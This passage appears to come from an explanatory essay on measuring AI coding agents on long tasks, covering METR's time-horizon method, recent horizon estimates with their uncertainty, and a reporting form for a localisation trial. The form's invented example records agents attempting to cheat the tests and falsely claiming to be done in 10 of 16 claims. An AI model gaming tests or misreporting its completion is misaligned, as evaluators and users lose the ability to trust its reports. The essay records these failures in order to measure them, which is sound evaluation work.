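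Other studies have found large gaps of this sort. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, in which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each one started from correct code and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. In SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or more on separate milestones, but at most 38.03% when they worked through them continuously. Neither study multiplied the stage results to get an expected rate, so neither shows how much of the gap is larger than accumulated errors would explain.

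Measuring the residual precisely takes many runs. With ten full runs and ten runs of each stage, the paper's formula for the residual's uncertainty gives the example a standard error of 0.44, too large to distinguish 0.51 from zero. Fifty full runs and 400 stage runs would reduce it to 0.20. The formula also assumes independent results, so it understates the uncertainty.

Unaided localisation poses a more basic difficulty. Giving an agent a correct copy of the application and the instruction "now supply the plural forms" tells it that plural forms are part of the job. If it does worse on them in the full run, it may never have thought of them. Peng and colleagues recognise this and recommend testing each stage with and without a stated goal. They report no experiment of their own and found no study that carries out their whole procedure.

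The owner can ignore the residual, because the pass rate of full runs already shows how often the agent can localise the software unaided. The residual is more useful to the people who build the agent. They would look at memory and error recovery if it were large, and at the weakest single step if it were near zero.

### METR's time horizon, step by step

Task length also needs a unit. Lines of code and tokens both vary with the tools, so METR, the research organisation whose maintainers reviewed the SWE-bench patches, measures length in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, in expert human time, at which it would succeed with a given reliability. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in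 *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out its current form:

1. METR collects tasks with automatic scoring, such as writing a function or training a classifier. The current set has 228.
2. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four attempts per task. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. For 29% of tasks this was impossible or unreliable, so METR uses an expert's value.
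3. The agent attempts every task several times without help. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight runs per task.
4. METR fits a curve for the chance of success *p* on a task of length *t*: ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t. The value of α shows how capable the agent is, and β how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer.
5. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses one half, which is t = 2^(α/β).

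Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor*. Those two points determine the curve, with β = 0.95 and α = 5.49. On that curve, the model has a 5% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours.

The shape of the curve is a modelling choice. If errors accumulated at a constant rate per minute of work, as they do in the eight-step calculation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of success would halve with every 55 minutes added to the task. On this assumption, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) predicts an 80% horizon of 18 minutes, close to METR's 20, but only a 0.2% chance of success on the eight-hour task, compared with 5% from METR's curve. Results on short tasks can't show which curve is right for long ones.

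A horizon is also easy to misread as the time an agent can work unattended, a mistake *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns against. An agent may need ten minutes for a task that takes a person eight hours.

### The latest estimates and how far to trust them

Horizons have grown quickly. Kwa and colleagues put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes in 2025 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon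 doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The individual figures are uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left too few failures to find its limit. Human times for long tasks are also a weakness, since as of January METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

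*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both results support the claim that agents are improving quickly, but they also make a single horizon a poor guide to one particular job.

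Time horizons are much shorter on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The 50% horizon on these tasks is therefore below four hours, rather than a week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* attributes such gaps to benchmarks that favour tasks a program can mark as right or wrong. Lee makes the same point about METR's tasks, which are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. The size of the gap is uncertain because OpenAI's figures are estimates.

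Success rates also depend on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A horizon averaged over many kinds of software task could be far too high or too low for localisation.

### Placing a localisation job on the scale

To place the booking application on METR's scale, the evaluator would need to know how long people take to localise it. Suppose three experienced developers, each with translators on call, do the job in 60, 80 and 120 hours. The geometric mean is 83 hours.

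Suppose also that an agent has a 40-hour horizon, about a working week, and the same β as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's curve gives it a 27% chance on the 83-hour job. If its horizon is off by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 in either direction, the chance could be anywhere from 11% to 54%, even before allowing for the difference between localisation and METR's tasks. That range is too wide for the prediction to replace running the agent.

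A horizon for localisation would need many jobs of different lengths, since one job gives only one point on the curve. The shortest could be adding Austrian German to an application that already has German, and the longest a conversion like Slack's. If Slack's ten people worked full time for nine to twelve months, the conversion took 15,000 to 20,000 hours, far longer than any task METR has timed. The evaluator would also have to decide whether to count the translators' hours or the time from start to finish, which differ when several people work at once. Every job would need automatic scoring, which leaves out native speakers' judgement of the text. Nobody appears to have built such a set, and it would cost far more than a trial on one application.

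### A reporting form

A trial of one agent on one application is useful if the report includes the facts readers need to interpret the score. The example column uses the same 20 invented runs as the discussion of false completion claims, and seven of those runs passed.

| Field | What to enter | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Size, languages and exact request | 600 strings; de-DE and ar-EG; bare goal |
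| Agent | Model, harness, version numbers and reasoning setting | As the run logs recorded them |
| Date | When the runs took place | 1 to 4 December 2026 |
| Budget | Limits on time and tokens, and whether the agent knew them | 8 hours, 50 million tokens, agent not told |
| Runs | Number started, with a reason for each discarded run | 21 started; 1 discarded because the container never opened |
| Pass rate | Successes, total and interval | 7 of 20, or 35% (18% to 57%) |
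| Repeated success | pass^3, counted from the runs | 3% |
| Parts | Result for each part of the product | Booking works in 15 runs, emails in 8 |
| Cheating | Attempts, successes and how the evaluator looked for them | 2 attempts, neither passed; a person read every trajectory |
| Completion claims | False claims among all claims to be done | 10 of 16 |
| Cost | Total, and total divided by successful runs | $2,800; $400 per success |
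| Interventions | Number of each kind | No corrections or rescues; 12 answers about currency |
| Human baseline | Who did the job, how long it took and how their work scored | 3 developers: 60, 80 and 120 hours; 2 of 3 passed |

Cost per success is more informative than cost per run. An agent that costs $140 a run and passes one time in three costs $420 per success, more than an agent that costs $300 a run and always passes. Neither figure includes the cost of checking which runs passed. For the booking application, reading ten runs in both languages took an estimated 240 hours, so checking could cost more than the agent.

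Evaluators will be most tempted to skip the human baseline because it is slow and expensive, but even one developer's version is worth having if it goes through the same hidden tests as the agent's. If a competent developer's version fails the test for Arabic plurals, the evaluator should check the test for faults before blaming the agent.
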